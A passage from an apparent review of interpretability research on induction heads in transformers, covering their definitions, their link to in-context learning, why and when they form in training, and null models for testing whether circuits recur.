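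A head can meet the first definition but not the second. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, found that two of the ten heads with the highest attention scores in a language model with 1 billion weights lowered the probability of the token they attended to. Six of the top ten did so in a second model, which the team had trained in a way that rewarded copying less.

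Other heads are borderline cases. In a model with 13 billion weights, Olsson and colleagues found a head that helps with translation. When a text contains the same sentence in English, French and German, the head attends to the earlier word whose translation should come next. On random tokens it scored 0.85 for attention but only 0.20 for copying, compared with 0.75 and 0.89 for a head that copies literally. They counted both as induction heads and suggested that later layers process the translation head's output further.

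The behaviour can also occur without the usual mechanism. Olsson and colleagues report evidence that GPT-2 has induction heads that use token positions instead. In the example, an earlier head would attend from the second "red" to the first and copy its position, 1. The induction head would then attend to the next position, 2. GPT-2 can do this because, unlike many other models, it writes each token's position into the residual stream.

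A change to the architecture can even make the earlier head unnecessary. Olsson and colleagues trained models in which each key was a mixture of the keys for the current and previous tokens:

k′(j) = a k(j) + (1 − a) k(j−1),

where the network learns a value of *a* between 0 and 1 for each head. Induction then needs only one layer. The two-layer condition is therefore a limit on standard transformers, and does not apply to every network with attention.

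| Case | Attends to the right token | Raises its logit | Uses an earlier head's record of the previous token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer models of Elhage and colleagues | yes | yes | yes |
| Suppressing heads of Şahin and colleagues | yes | no | not established |
| Translation head | yes | weakly | not established |
| Position-based heads in GPT-2 | yes | yes | no, uses a position |
| One layer with mixed keys | yes | yes | no, mixing is built in |

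A count of "induction heads" therefore depends on the definition. Most large surveys use the attention score because it takes little compute, so their counts can include heads that suppress copying.

### The link to in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to improve at a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. For example, given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model may answer "Cairo". Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large transformers. They called their evidence preliminary and indirect.

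"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th, which shows how much the additional context helps. Across 34 models, this difference rose abruptly early in training, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. It went from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and then stayed there, in both small and large models. Since loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, a difference of 0.4 means that the probability the model gives the correct token is typically about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50.

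Induction heads formed in the same period as the improvement in in-context learning. Predictions changed most on repeated text. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" the first time it followed "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then. One-layer models developed no induction heads and little in-context learning. When each token's attention key was mixed with the previous token's key, the improvement appeared in one-layer models too, and it appeared earlier in deeper models.

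The strongest evidence came from ablating the induction heads in small models without MLPs, which eliminated almost all of the improvement from context. But Olsson and colleagues did no ablations in their largest models, and they acknowledged another possible explanation for the timing. The models may have first learned at this point to combine heads in different layers, which would enable both induction heads and other mechanisms that help the models use context.

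### Function vector heads

Later ablations showed that the choice of measure matters greatly. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output represents the task that the prompt's examples demonstrate. To find function vector heads, researchers average each head's output over many prompts for one task, such as naming capitals. They then give the model prompts with shuffled example answers, replace the head's output with the average, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

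Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights, and took the top 2 percent of heads by induction score and the top 2 percent by function vector score. The two groups did not overlap in seven models, and overlapped by 5 to 15 percent in the other five. But the scores were correlated. Function vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so ablating many induction heads would also remove some function vector heads.

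Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads while sparing the top function vector heads, and vice versa, to separate the effects of the two groups. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples in each prompt. In models with more than 1 billion weights, ablating the induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as ablating random heads, while ablating the function vector heads reduced it substantially. In the smallest model, the two groups mattered about equally.

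By contrast, the loss difference that Olsson and colleagues had used depended more on induction heads than on function vector heads in models with more than 345 million weights, though the gap narrowed as the models got larger. The earlier finding therefore holds for using context to predict ordinary text, but not for learning tasks from examples.

Sparing the heads that score highly on both measures leaves open whether they contribute through induction, function vectors or both. The ablation does show that heads specialized in induction contribute little to these tasks. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, and suggested that induction might help models learn the function vector mechanism. Ablating heads after training cannot test this, because it cannot affect which heads develop.

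### Suppressing or encouraging induction during training

Şahin and colleagues made that test possible by changing the training. They trained two models with 1 billion weights on the same text. For one, they left out the loss on every token that completed a repeat of an earlier pair. If "red fox" has already appeared, for example, the loss excludes the model's prediction of "fox" after another "red". This removed 31.7 percent of the tokens from the loss.

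After 5,000 training steps, the ordinary model correctly continued repeated random sequences 93.7 percent of the time, and the altered model did so 13.3 percent of the time. A third model, trained with the same number of tokens left out at random, scored 93.5 percent. The loss of copying therefore came from which tokens were left out, not how many.

They then tested 34 tasks that require more than copying, such as naming capitals or translating words. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance. They therefore ran a second version in which the right answer never appeared in the examples.

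| Measure | Ordinary training | Copying suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that ever exceeded an attention score of 0.8, out of 128 | 12 | 1 |
| Accuracy on the 34 tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Accuracy when the answer is not among the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The altered model learned these tasks at about the same time as the ordinary one, without the abrupt change that Olsson and colleagues described. It also developed function vector heads, which still mattered for the tasks. This counts against the idea that a model must form strong induction heads first. The ordinary model's lower score in the last row suggests that it sometimes copied a wrong answer from the examples.

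The suppression was incomplete. By the end of training, the altered model's accuracy on repeated random tokens was 66 percent below the ordinary model's, so a weak form of induction could still have helped. A stricter version, which also left out near-repeats such as the same word with and without a leading space, widened the gap to 89 percent. When the answer was not among the examples, the stricter version and the ordinary model differed significantly on 26 tasks, and the stricter version did better on 16 of them. A check with 2.8 billion weights gave similar results, but accuracy was low throughout, and larger models doing harder tasks might behave differently. Şahin and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which Wang and Murfet prevented induction heads from forming in a model with 3 million weights by changing how much each token counted in training.

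The altered model was much worse at predicting ordinary text. Its loss after 5,000 training steps was 3.76, against 2.67 for the ordinary model, which typically gave the correct token about three times as much probability. This gap probably overstates how much induction contributes, because the altered model also seems to have learned to avoid repetition. But a large gap fits the finding that almost a third of the tokens complete a repeated pair, since copying can help predict those tokens.

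In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) instead encouraged induction by adding short sequences of random tokens, each followed by a copy of itself, to the training text of models with 0.13 to 1 billion weights. Induction heads became more active, but performance on tasks with examples in the prompt did not consistently improve. Ablating the top 2 percent of induction heads in each layer reduced performance more than ablating random heads, and the largest relative drop was in the models trained only on natural text. The extra copying practice therefore seems to have produced induction heads that were partly redundant. However, some of the damage may have come from heads that also produce function vectors, which the comparison with random heads does not rule out.

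Other tasks depend heavily on induction heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the effect of ablating heads in models that had to learn the structure of artificial token sequences from the prompt. Ablating the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to chance performance and made a model with 3 billion much worse. Ablating the same number of other heads had little effect. These results are compatible with Yin and Steinhardt's, because predicting such sequences depends on what followed each token earlier in the prompt, while naming Egypt's capital does not.

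### The same task in other architectures

Some language models use recurrence instead of attention. These models, which include state-space models, process text in order and update a fixed-size summary rather than comparing the current token with every earlier one. Some also contain short convolutions, which mix each position with the few before it. Because these models have no attention heads, they cannot literally contain induction heads, but they might still perform the same computation.

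In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small two-layer models on associative recall. A prompt such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C" lists key-value pairs and ends with a query, here C, for which the correct answer is 3. To find out how each model solved the task, they changed the relevant key in the prompt, which made the model answer incorrectly. They then restored the original activations between the first and second layers at a single position.

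If restoring the activations at the value (the 3) recovers the correct answer, the first layer must have already stored the key there, as a previous-token head does. If restoring them at the query (the final C) recovers it, the first layer must have already retrieved the answer. The table gives the probability of the correct answer for the largest version of each model.

| Model | Original prompt | Key changed | Restored at value | Restored at query |
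|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0% | 4.8% | 100.0% | 4.3% |
| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 84.7% |
| Hyena | 29.9% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 29.9% |

The transformer and Based both use the two-step induction method. Based alternates short convolutions with a cheaper form of attention, and a convolution replaces the previous-token head. Mamba, DeltaNet and Hyena instead retrieve the answer directly in the first layer. Arora and colleagues cite a proof that this direct method can store less than induction as the amount of information grows, so the difference affects performance as well as circuit structure.

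In Mamba's first layer, a short convolution combines nearby tokens, and the state-space component then retrieves the answer. Mamba failed the task without the convolution or with one that covered only the current token, but a convolution covering two tokens was enough. In nine of the ten successful models that Arora and colleagues examined, the convolution carried information about the key to the next key in the list instead of to the value. They still count this as induction because the model first associates the key with its value and then retrieves the value.

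Recall, like divisive normalization, can therefore be implemented by different mechanisms. Whether the same is true of induction depends on how broadly we define it. If induction only means associating a key with a value and later retrieving the value, almost any solution to the task would qualify, and we would learn little from finding it in a new model. A definition that also requires the model to store the key at the value's position is more informative, because Mamba, DeltaNet and Hyena don't do this on associative recall.

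Arora and colleagues designed a second task in which a key and its value need not be adjacent, as with "John" and "chicken" in "John decided to have chicken". With its convolutions, Mamba again retrieved the answer within a single layer. When trained without them, it still learned the task, but restoring the activations at the value now rescued the answer, as in a transformer. The same architecture can therefore use either method, depending on the task and on which components are available during training.

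## Why induction heads form

Standard transformers usually develop induction heads early in training. This might be because the task can't be done any other way, because these heads give the best predictions, or because gradient descent reaches this circuit first. Evidence supports each explanation, but most of it comes from models far smaller than the ones people use.

### Does the task require two layers?

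Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved a limit on what one layer can do. In their version of the task, the model must perform induction at every position, using the most recent match if there are several. Suppose a one-layer transformer has h attention heads, vectors of m numbers and p bits of precision per number. If it gives the right answer for every sequence of n tokens, then

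hmp ≥ (n − 1)/(2C),

where C is a constant. A two-layer transformer needs only a fixed number of heads and dimensions, and a precision that grows with the logarithm of n. Going from a thousand tokens to a million therefore raises the one-layer minimum a thousandfold, but only doubles the precision that two layers need.

The proof uses the transformer to send a message from Alice to Bob. Alice has a list of k bits, and Bob needs one of them. Alice doesn't know which one, so her message must contain at least k bits. The proof writes the list as a sequence with a marker before each bit, "?" before the one Bob wants and 0 before the others, and adds a final "?". If the list is 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second bit, the sequence is 0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?. The correct output at the final "?" is the token after the earlier "?", which is the bit Bob wants.

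In a one-layer transformer, each head's output at the last position is a weighted average over the sequence. The weight and value of each of Alice's bits depend only on that bit, its position and the final "?", so she can calculate her share of the average without knowing where Bob's marker is. For each head she sends m averaged numbers and their total weight, which takes about Cmp bits. Bob adds the markers' share and computes the answer. The whole message has Chmp bits, and it must contain at least k. Since n = 2k + 1, the bound follows. The argument fails with two layers because the first layer can copy each marker to the bit after it, so Alice can no longer calculate her share without knowing where Bob's marker is.

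This proof does not rely on an unproved conjecture, unlike the known bounds for deeper transformers on multi-step versions of the task. It also allows any functions for the queries, keys, values and final output, so adding an MLP after the attention layer would not help. But it assumes that each key depends on a single position, so the one-layer models of Olsson and colleagues, which mixed neighbouring keys, are not counterexamples.

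The bound is weaker in practice than it sounds. A layer with 12 heads, 64 numbers per head and 16 bits per number has an hmp of 12,288. Even if C were 1, the inequality would rule out this layer only for texts longer than 24,577 tokens. For shorter texts, a one-layer solution may exist but be hard to learn. Sanford and colleagues cite experiments by Bietti and colleagues in which one-layer transformers were difficult to train on a version of the task, while two-layer transformers were not.

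The theorem also doesn't determine which circuit forms, since heads that use positions, like those in GPT-2, can solve the same task. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a guide to constructing transformers by hand, notes that the task has several variants with slightly different solutions. Matching on more tokens may require more layers. Under an additional assumption, *Transformers on Markov Data* (2024) proves that two attention layers with one head each cannot match on the last four or more tokens. The task-demand explanation therefore accounts for the number of layers better than for which heads form.

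### The best predictor for a random sequence

Nobody can work out the best possible predictor for ordinary text, so Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained small transformers on Markov chains, random sequences in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. Each training sequence came from a new chain with random probabilities, so the model had to estimate them from the sequence.

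The best estimate comes from counting. If there are k symbols and all sets of transition probabilities are equally likely beforehand, the probability that j comes after i is

(c(i,j) + 1)/(N(i) + k),

where c(i,j) is the number of times j has followed i so far and N(i) is the number of times any symbol has followed i. Suppose the sequence is A B A B A C A. B has followed A twice and C has followed it once, so the estimate for B is (2 + 1)/(3 + 3), or 50 percent. The table compares this with simpler rules.

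| Rule | A next | B next | C next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 17% | 50% | 33% |
| Average over all matches | 0% | 67% | 33% |
| Copy the latest match | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Overall frequency of each symbol | 57% | 29% | 14% |

An induction head that divides its attention equally among all the matches follows the second rule. Edelman and colleagues call it a statistical induction head. Its predictions approach the best estimate as the sequence gets longer, because the added 1 and k change that estimate less. After 300 transitions from A in the same proportions, the best estimate for B is 66.3 percent, almost the same as the average over matches.

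The two-layer models came close to the best possible loss, and their attention showed the usual two-step circuit, with the second layer attending to all the matches. One-layer models did not reach this solution. When the next symbol depended on the previous two, models with three heads per layer came close to the optimum, but models with one head per layer did no better than predicting from the current symbol alone.

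This is a good optimality explanation of the models' predictions. The measure is the training loss, and the alternatives include every possible predictor. But the optimum depends on the data. If every sequence came from the same chain, a model would do best to memorize that chain and ignore the counts. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that Edelman and colleagues assumed unlimited training data and did not test how well the models perform on a different distribution of chains. Any other circuit that produced the same counts would be just as good, so the optimum explains the prediction rule better than it explains the circuit.

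The optimum also does not explain the order of learning. The models first gave every symbol the same probability, then used overall frequencies, and only later switched abruptly to counting transitions. When Edelman and colleagues trained models on chains in which overall frequencies carry no information, the models learned to count transitions much faster, even when tested on the original chains. The frequency stage therefore seems to delay learning the better solution.

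### Trading accuracy against complexity

A model trained on a limited set of tasks can often do better by memorizing them than by learning a general rule. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) examines why transformers often learn the general rule first anyway. It uses rational analysis, an approach from cognitive science that explains behaviour as the best adaptation to the data within limits on computation.

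In the simplest task, each sequence lists balls drawn from one of D urns, and the model predicts the next ball. A memorizing predictor stores the contents of all D urns and infers which one the balls probably came from. A generalizing predictor uses only the counts of balls drawn so far, so it also works for new urns. The memorizing predictor has a lower loss on the training urns but has to store more information.

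Wurgaft and colleagues treat training as a weighing of evidence between the two. After N training steps, the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorizing is

η = γN^(1−α)(L_G − L_M) − ln 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β).

L_G and L_M are the average losses of the generalizing and memorizing predictors. K_G and K_M are their complexities, estimated from the compressed size of each predictor's code and data. The model's output should be a weighted average of the two predictions, with a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−η)) on the memorizing predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted α, β and γ to the behaviour of trained transformers.

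Early in training N is small, so the complexity term dominates and the general rule wins. The loss term grows with N, and memorizing takes over when η passes zero, at

N* = [ln 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β) / (γ(L_G − L_M))]^(1/(1−α)).

If α were 0.5, the exponent would be 2, so halving the loss advantage of memorizing would make the switch take four times as long. Adding urns makes memorizing more complex, and with enough urns the two predictors give similar answers. The formula therefore predicts that the delay grows faster than the number of urns. Trained transformers followed this prediction well, except at the last two points. The model also worked in conditions that Wurgaft and colleagues had not used to fit it. On a regression task, it explained an average of 97 percent of the variance in the transformers' predictions.

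The theory fits a lot of data with only three fitted numbers. But it estimates one of them, β, which sets how heavily complexity counts, from the behaviour it is supposed to explain, whereas Dekel and Alon measured how much making the protein slowed growth. Wurgaft and colleagues' results are good evidence that transformers learn simple general rules first, and induction may be one such rule. However, they did not test induction heads directly, because they compared outputs rather than circuits. Predicting balls from an urn also doesn't need induction, since the order of the balls doesn't matter.

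### How gradient descent builds the circuit

An induction head needs an earlier head that records the previous token, but that record seems to have no use without the induction head. Feed-forward loops raised a similar problem, since a partial loop may not benefit the cell. Muşat and colleagues showed how gradient descent avoids the problem in a simplified two-layer transformer. In their task, the prompt contains N items, each followed by its label, and then repeats one item, whose label the model has to supply.

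The model has 28D² weights, where D is the length of each item's vector, so it has 114,688 weights when D is 64. Muşat and colleagues proved that 19 numbers describe all of them throughout training, assuming that all weights start at zero and each step uses the average gradient over all possible data. The vectors are equally likely to point in any direction, so rotating them all together leaves the data statistically unchanged. The average gradient therefore has no preferred direction either, which restricts each block of weights to a very simple form.

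In experiments, only three of the 19 numbers became large. The first makes each label attend to the item before it, the second makes the repeated item attend to the label with the matching record, and the third turns the retrieved label into the output. When Muşat and colleagues let only these three change, the circuit formed slightly sooner.

The three parts develop in reverse order. Untrained attention is spread evenly, so the second layer at first returns an average of the whole prompt. In a prompt with N pairs, this average contains the correct label with a strength of about 1/N, which is enough for the output part to start growing. The matching part grows next. Its signal is weaker, about 1/N², because it also depends on the untrained first layer. Once matching works, the first layer gets a strong signal and learns quickly. The total time therefore grows as N², so twice as many pairs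 take about four times as long. This result also assumes, among other things, that only the three numbers can change, that all the input vectors are at right angles to each other, and that the repeated item is always the last one.

Each part is slightly useful before the others exist, because an untrained head already does a weak version of its job. Edelman and colleagues also found, in a simplified model, that the second layer starts to learn first. Their analysis predicted that as the first layer learns to look one symbol back, it also begins to look three and five symbols back, which doesn't help. They found the same pattern in real transformers shortly before the circuit formed.

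Muşat and colleagues follow one training path from one starting point, so they give an ordinary causal explanation. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, come closer to an equilibrium explanation, but only for the previous-token head. They studied a single attention layer whose task was to output the previous token at every position. They calculated which attention pattern is most probable given the data and a preference for small weights, instead of following the training.

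Evenly spread attention competes with attention to the previous token. With the usual softmax, the most probable pattern switches abruptly from the first to the second once there are enough training sequences, about 300 in the main experiment. For sequences of L tokens, this threshold grows roughly as L(ln L)², so going from 100 tokens to 200 multiplies it by about 2.6. With linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, the previous-token pattern develops gradually.

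All the softmax networks that Lavie and colleagues trained reached the predicted pattern. Some runs with linear attention could fail to reach it, so the researchers reported only the runs that did. Ignoring the path that training takes therefore seems safe in this task for softmax attention but not for linear attention. The threshold is in the amount of training data, not the training time, so the theory does not directly explain why induction heads appear suddenly during a single run.

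### When induction appears and then fades

In some experiments, the circuit forms and later disappears. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers on 12,800 kinds of handwritten character, each with a fixed label. Each prompt contains two characters with their labels, followed by another drawing of one of them, which the model has to label.

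The model can use induction, copying the label next to the matching character in the prompt. It can also learn which label belongs to each character and look for that label anywhere in the prompt. Singh and colleagues distinguished these methods by swapping the two labels in the prompt. Suppose X normally has label 24 and Y has 25. If the prompt pairs X with 25 and Y with 24, then for the query X, induction gives 25 and the stored-label method gives 24.

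The models used induction at first, both induction and stored labels between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, and mainly stored labels after that. The second-layer heads hardly changed during the switch, but the first-layer heads stopped attending to the previous token and attended to the current one instead. When Singh and colleagues put the final second layer into earlier versions of the model, those versions behaved almost as before, except the ones from the very start of training. The switch must therefore have happened in the first layer.

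The shared second layer helps explain why models develop a circuit during training and later stop using it. When the labels changed randomly from prompt to prompt, only induction could work, yet models trained from scratch struggled to learn it. They learned it quickly if they started with the finished second layer from an ordinary run. Second layers from models trained to use only the stored-label method also worked, but only if taken after roughly 10 million to 32 million training sequences. A model that had fully learned the stored-label method did not develop induction when Singh and colleagues switched it to the ordinary data.

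These results count against an equilibrium explanation of induction in this task. The stored-label method is the better candidate for an equilibrium, since models reached it both from scratch and from several partly trained states. Models pass through induction before reaching that method, so explaining induction requires describing how the model changes during training.

Induction did last when the prompt contained the exact drawing used in the question, both in the small model and in one with 12 layers. Singh and colleagues suggest that induction then works as well as the stored-label method, so the model ends up using whichever forms faster. This fits the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues, in which the time until the switch grows without limit as the loss advantage of memorizing approaches zero. But if both methods are equally good, a model that already had the stored labels would also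 gain little by changing, so the outcome would depend on which method formed first.

### When language models form induction heads

None of these experiments used ordinary text. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained language models with 50 million to 350 million weights on English web text, and examined published models with up to 7 billion. If each update uses B passages of C tokens, induction heads start to form after about

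U = 574,000/(B^0.37 C^0.62)

updates. With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the length of the passages reduces the number of updates by about 35 percent but raises the number of tokens by 30 percent. The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986, and the size of the model made no significant difference. The timing also varied little between random starts.

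In language models, longer contexts therefore make induction heads form after fewer updates, whereas in the task of Muşat and colleagues they delay formation. Aoyama and colleagues discuss a similar conflict with another study of recall. In an artificial recall task, a longer context mainly adds distracting items. In ordinary text, it also gives the model more tokens per update and more repeated pairs to learn from. The N² rule is a result about one task, and it predicts the opposite of the effect that context length has in language models.

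Researchers who have watched other runs can use the formula to predict, from the settings alone, when the previous-token head will appear. Lavie and colleagues argue from their abrupt transition that nothing observable gives warning before the head appears, and that may still be true within a single run.

To find out which properties of text matter, Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on artificial text with natural word-pair statistics. They varied how often a token recurred after appearing in an earlier pair (frequency) and how often the same token followed it again (reliability). Induction heads formed when reliability exceeded roughly

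0.156 × frequency^(−0.378).

At a frequency of 10 percent, induction heads need a reliability of about 37 percent to form. Reliability matters more than the total number of repeats. Heads formed when frequency was 10 percent and reliability was 50 percent, but not when frequency was 50 percent and reliability was 10 percent, even though 5 percent of tokens complete a repeated pair in both cases.

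Induction heads do not always form, even when copying would improve a model's predictions. Aoyama and colleagues generated text in which each token was independent of the one before it, apart from the repeats they added. Even when frequency and reliability were both 90 percent, the models developed no heads with a high induction score. In one version, all 10,000 tokens were otherwise equally likely, so the best predictor would certainly copy. Other measures detected partial copying in some of these models. Still, the result suggests that gradient descent needs some dependence between neighbouring tokens to find the full circuit, a requirement that can't be explained by the best predictor alone.

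For language models, the best-supported explanation is therefore causal. Text contains many reliable repeats and copying them lowers the loss, so gradient descent finds a copying circuit early in training if the model has enough layers. Şahin and colleagues supported this directly by leaving repeated pairs out of the loss, which prevented nearly all strong induction heads from forming in a model with 1 billion weights. The formula of Aoyama and colleagues covers larger models, but it is an empirical generalization in Merton's terms, because nobody has derived its exponents from a theory of training. The theories that do derive such quantities describe much simpler tasks.

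There is also no good evidence that induction fades in language models as it does with the handwritten characters. Olsson and colleagues' measure of in-context learning rose early in training and then stayed level. Some heads may change roles, though, since Yin and Steinhardt found that many function vector heads had higher induction scores earlier in training. A survey of induction heads in trained models would miss those heads, so it should also examine earlier stages of training.

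## Measuring whether circuits recur in trained networks

Aoyama and colleagues could predict when induction heads form because they could identify these heads in any transformer with an attention score. Most proposed circuits have no such score. Researchers who want to claim that one of them recurs need a way to recognize it in a second network and an estimate of how often they would find it by chance.

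### Why motif counts do not carry over

In a gene network, most possible connections are absent, so the ones that exist are informative. In a multilayer perceptron, engineers connect every neuron to every neuron in the next layer before training begins. With layers of 31, 20, 10 and 4 neurons, the network contains 62,500 bi-parallel patterns, in which one neuron acts on another through two intermediates. It contains no feed-forward loops, because no connection skips a layer. In a transformer, each head can read what every earlier layer wrote to the residual stream, so any three heads in different layers form a feed-forward loop. Twelve layers of 12 heads give 380,160 loops. Training changes none of these counts, and edge swapping cannot randomize a fully connected layer because every swap would create a connection that already exists.

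The connections differ in strength, so researchers can discard the weak ones and count patterns among the rest, but the count then depends on the cut-off. It also depends on the choice of nodes. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studies five language models that have between 234 and 1,188 nodes if a node is an attention head or a whole MLP, and between 229,376 and 350,208 if it is a single MLP neuron.

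Comparing the weights of two networks directly does not work, because the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. A layer of 64 neurons has about 10⁸⁹ possible orderings, all of which compute the same function. In many networks, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones also leaves the output unchanged. *Task-dependent clustering in permutation-aligned neural network weights* (Krauss, Schilling and colleagues, 2026) therefore matched up the neurons before comparing 30 small image classifiers, ten for each of three datasets. Networks trained on the same dataset had more similar weights than networks trained on different ones. The weights also differed between networks trained on the same images to name a digit and those trained to decide whether it was odd or even. Training therefore affects the weights in a repeatable way, at least in networks with one hidden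 layer, but this similarity does not identify a circuit.

### Choosing a null model

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which researchers showed photographs to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found apparent responses. Many methods for interpreting neural networks likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The paper recommends comparing each finding with null models, which are easy to build for a neural network. The table lists five null models relevant to circuits.

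| Null model | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | architecture and distribution of starting weights | everything learned |
| Trained network with shuffled weights | architecture and each layer's trained weight values | the arrangement of the weights |
| Network trained on shuffled labels or text | architecture, training method, frequency of each label or word | the relation the network would have learned |
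| Random circuit of equal size | the trained network and the number of parts | the choice of parts |
| Circuit for another task | the trained network and the search method | the task |

Two of these can give opposite answers. Suppose four input neurons connect to four output neurons through 16 weights, and we count only weights above a fixed cut-off. Before training, 4 of the 16 exceed it. Training makes the weights larger, so that 8 exceed it. Those 8 connections contain one bi-fan, in which two inputs both connect to the same two outputs.

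There are 6 pairs of inputs and 6 pairs of outputs, so a bi-fan could occur in 36 places. If the 4 strong weights of an untrained network fall at random, the probability that they form a bi-fan is

36 / 1,820 ≈ 0.02,

since there are 1,820 ways to choose 4 weights out of 16. Compared with untrained networks, one bi-fan is significant at the 5 percent level. Shuffling the trained weights keeps 8 strong ones, and the expected number of bi-fans is then

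36 × (8 × 7 × 6 × 5) / (16 × 15 × 14 × 13) ≈ 1.4.

The trained network contains one bi-fan, slightly fewer than expected if its weights were shuffled. Training produced the bi-fan only by making more weights large. To show that training favours a particular arrangement, a study must also find that arrangement more often than it occurs with shuffled weights.

Most of these comparisons take little compute. If a finding is stronger in the real network than in each of 20 random ones, the probability of this happening by chance is 1/21, just under 5 percent. Networks trained on shuffled data take more compute because each needs its own training run, but only they can separate the effect of what the network learned from the effect of training in general.

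Random circuits answer a narrower question, whether a proposed circuit matters more than other parts of the same network. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, point out that the difficulty of this comparison depends on how the researcher draws the random circuits. They also designed three stricter tests:

- The circuit and the full model should each outperform the other about equally often.
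- Once the circuit is gone, the remaining network's performance should be unrelated to the full model's.
- The circuit should contain no unnecessary connections.

Two hand-built circuits passed all three tests. Of four circuits found in trained transformers, the induction circuit did best, failing only the first test. However, a circuit passes each test unless the data reveal a problem, so passing is easier with a small sample.

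### Motifs found and motifs built in

Zambra, Maritan and Testolin's *Emergence of Network Motifs in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) was an early attempt to count motifs after training. They trained small perceptrons on two artificial classification tasks. They then discarded the weakest connections, which were the majority, and compared the counts of four- and five-node patterns in the remaining network with those in randomized copies. Several patterns had high Z-scores, including some that are common in the protein networks that carry signals inside cells.

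However, with two of the three weight initialization methods, much the same patterns stood out before training. The motifs therefore pass the comparison with randomized copies but largely fail the comparison with untrained networks, the reverse of the bi-fan example. With the third method, the initial Z-scores were closer to zero and training changed them more.

Networks that started with the third method also learned most slowly. Zambra and colleagues suggest that networks using the other two methods learned faster because they started with useful motifs. But the starting weights also differed in size, and this difference alone could affect learning speed. Among the connections that survived the cut-off, the average strength was 0.21 with the third method and 0.35 and 0.38 with the others. Zambra and colleagues also acknowledge that the layered design may produce some of the motifs. For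 example, if the randomized copies ignore the layers, they will contain connections that the real network could never have, and patterns typical of layered networks will seem unusually common.

More recent studies build motifs into the networks. In *Leveraging network motifs to improve artificial neural networks*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed 882,000 three-node motifs and ran 97,240 training experiments on networks with fixed wiring. Networks with coherent loops first learned the regions where the output changes most steeply, while networks with incoherent loops learned more evenly and were more robust to noise. As a control, the team used the same pattern without the connection between its two input nodes. In *A 1,805-day exploration revealing how network structure shapes artificial neural networks*, Zhang explains that the project began with networks whose wiring had evolved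 under simulated selection, but the motifs in those networks were too hard to control, so the team built its own collection of motifs.

*Functional building blocks of neural networks* (ICML 2026) takes a similar approach with 13 motifs. It classifies them by their dynamics, then builds them into recurrent networks in chosen proportions. The networks become more robust or more flexible depending on the mix.

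These experiments control the wiring better than the work on living bacteria could. They are good evidence of what a motif can do, but they do not show that gradient descent produces the motif when designers don't fix the wiring in advance. One test would be to train ordinary networks with and without noise. If incoherent loops form because they protect against noise, the networks trained with noise should contain more of them, even after controlling for weight size.

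### Recurrence across examples and tasks

Researchers can also look for functional recurrence by checking whether a network uses the same parts each time it performs a task. Li and Subramani did this for six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated how much the answer depended on each node and took the top 10 percent of nodes as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the nodes that appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits. They measured reuse as the average share of an example's circuit that belonged to the task's circuit.

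They then ablated each task's circuit and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from ablating the other tasks' circuits. The table gives the results for two methods of estimating a node's importance, EAP-IG and RelP.

| Nodes | Method | Median reuse | Extra accuracy lost with the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and whole MLPs | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and whole MLPs | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
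| Single neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Single neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLPs recur from one example to the next but are hardly specific to the task, while circuits of neurons are specific but rarely recur. Even so, the 3.9 percent reuse among neurons is more than chance would produce. If each example used a random tenth of the neurons, practically no neuron would appear in half of the 1,000 examples, and reuse would be zero.

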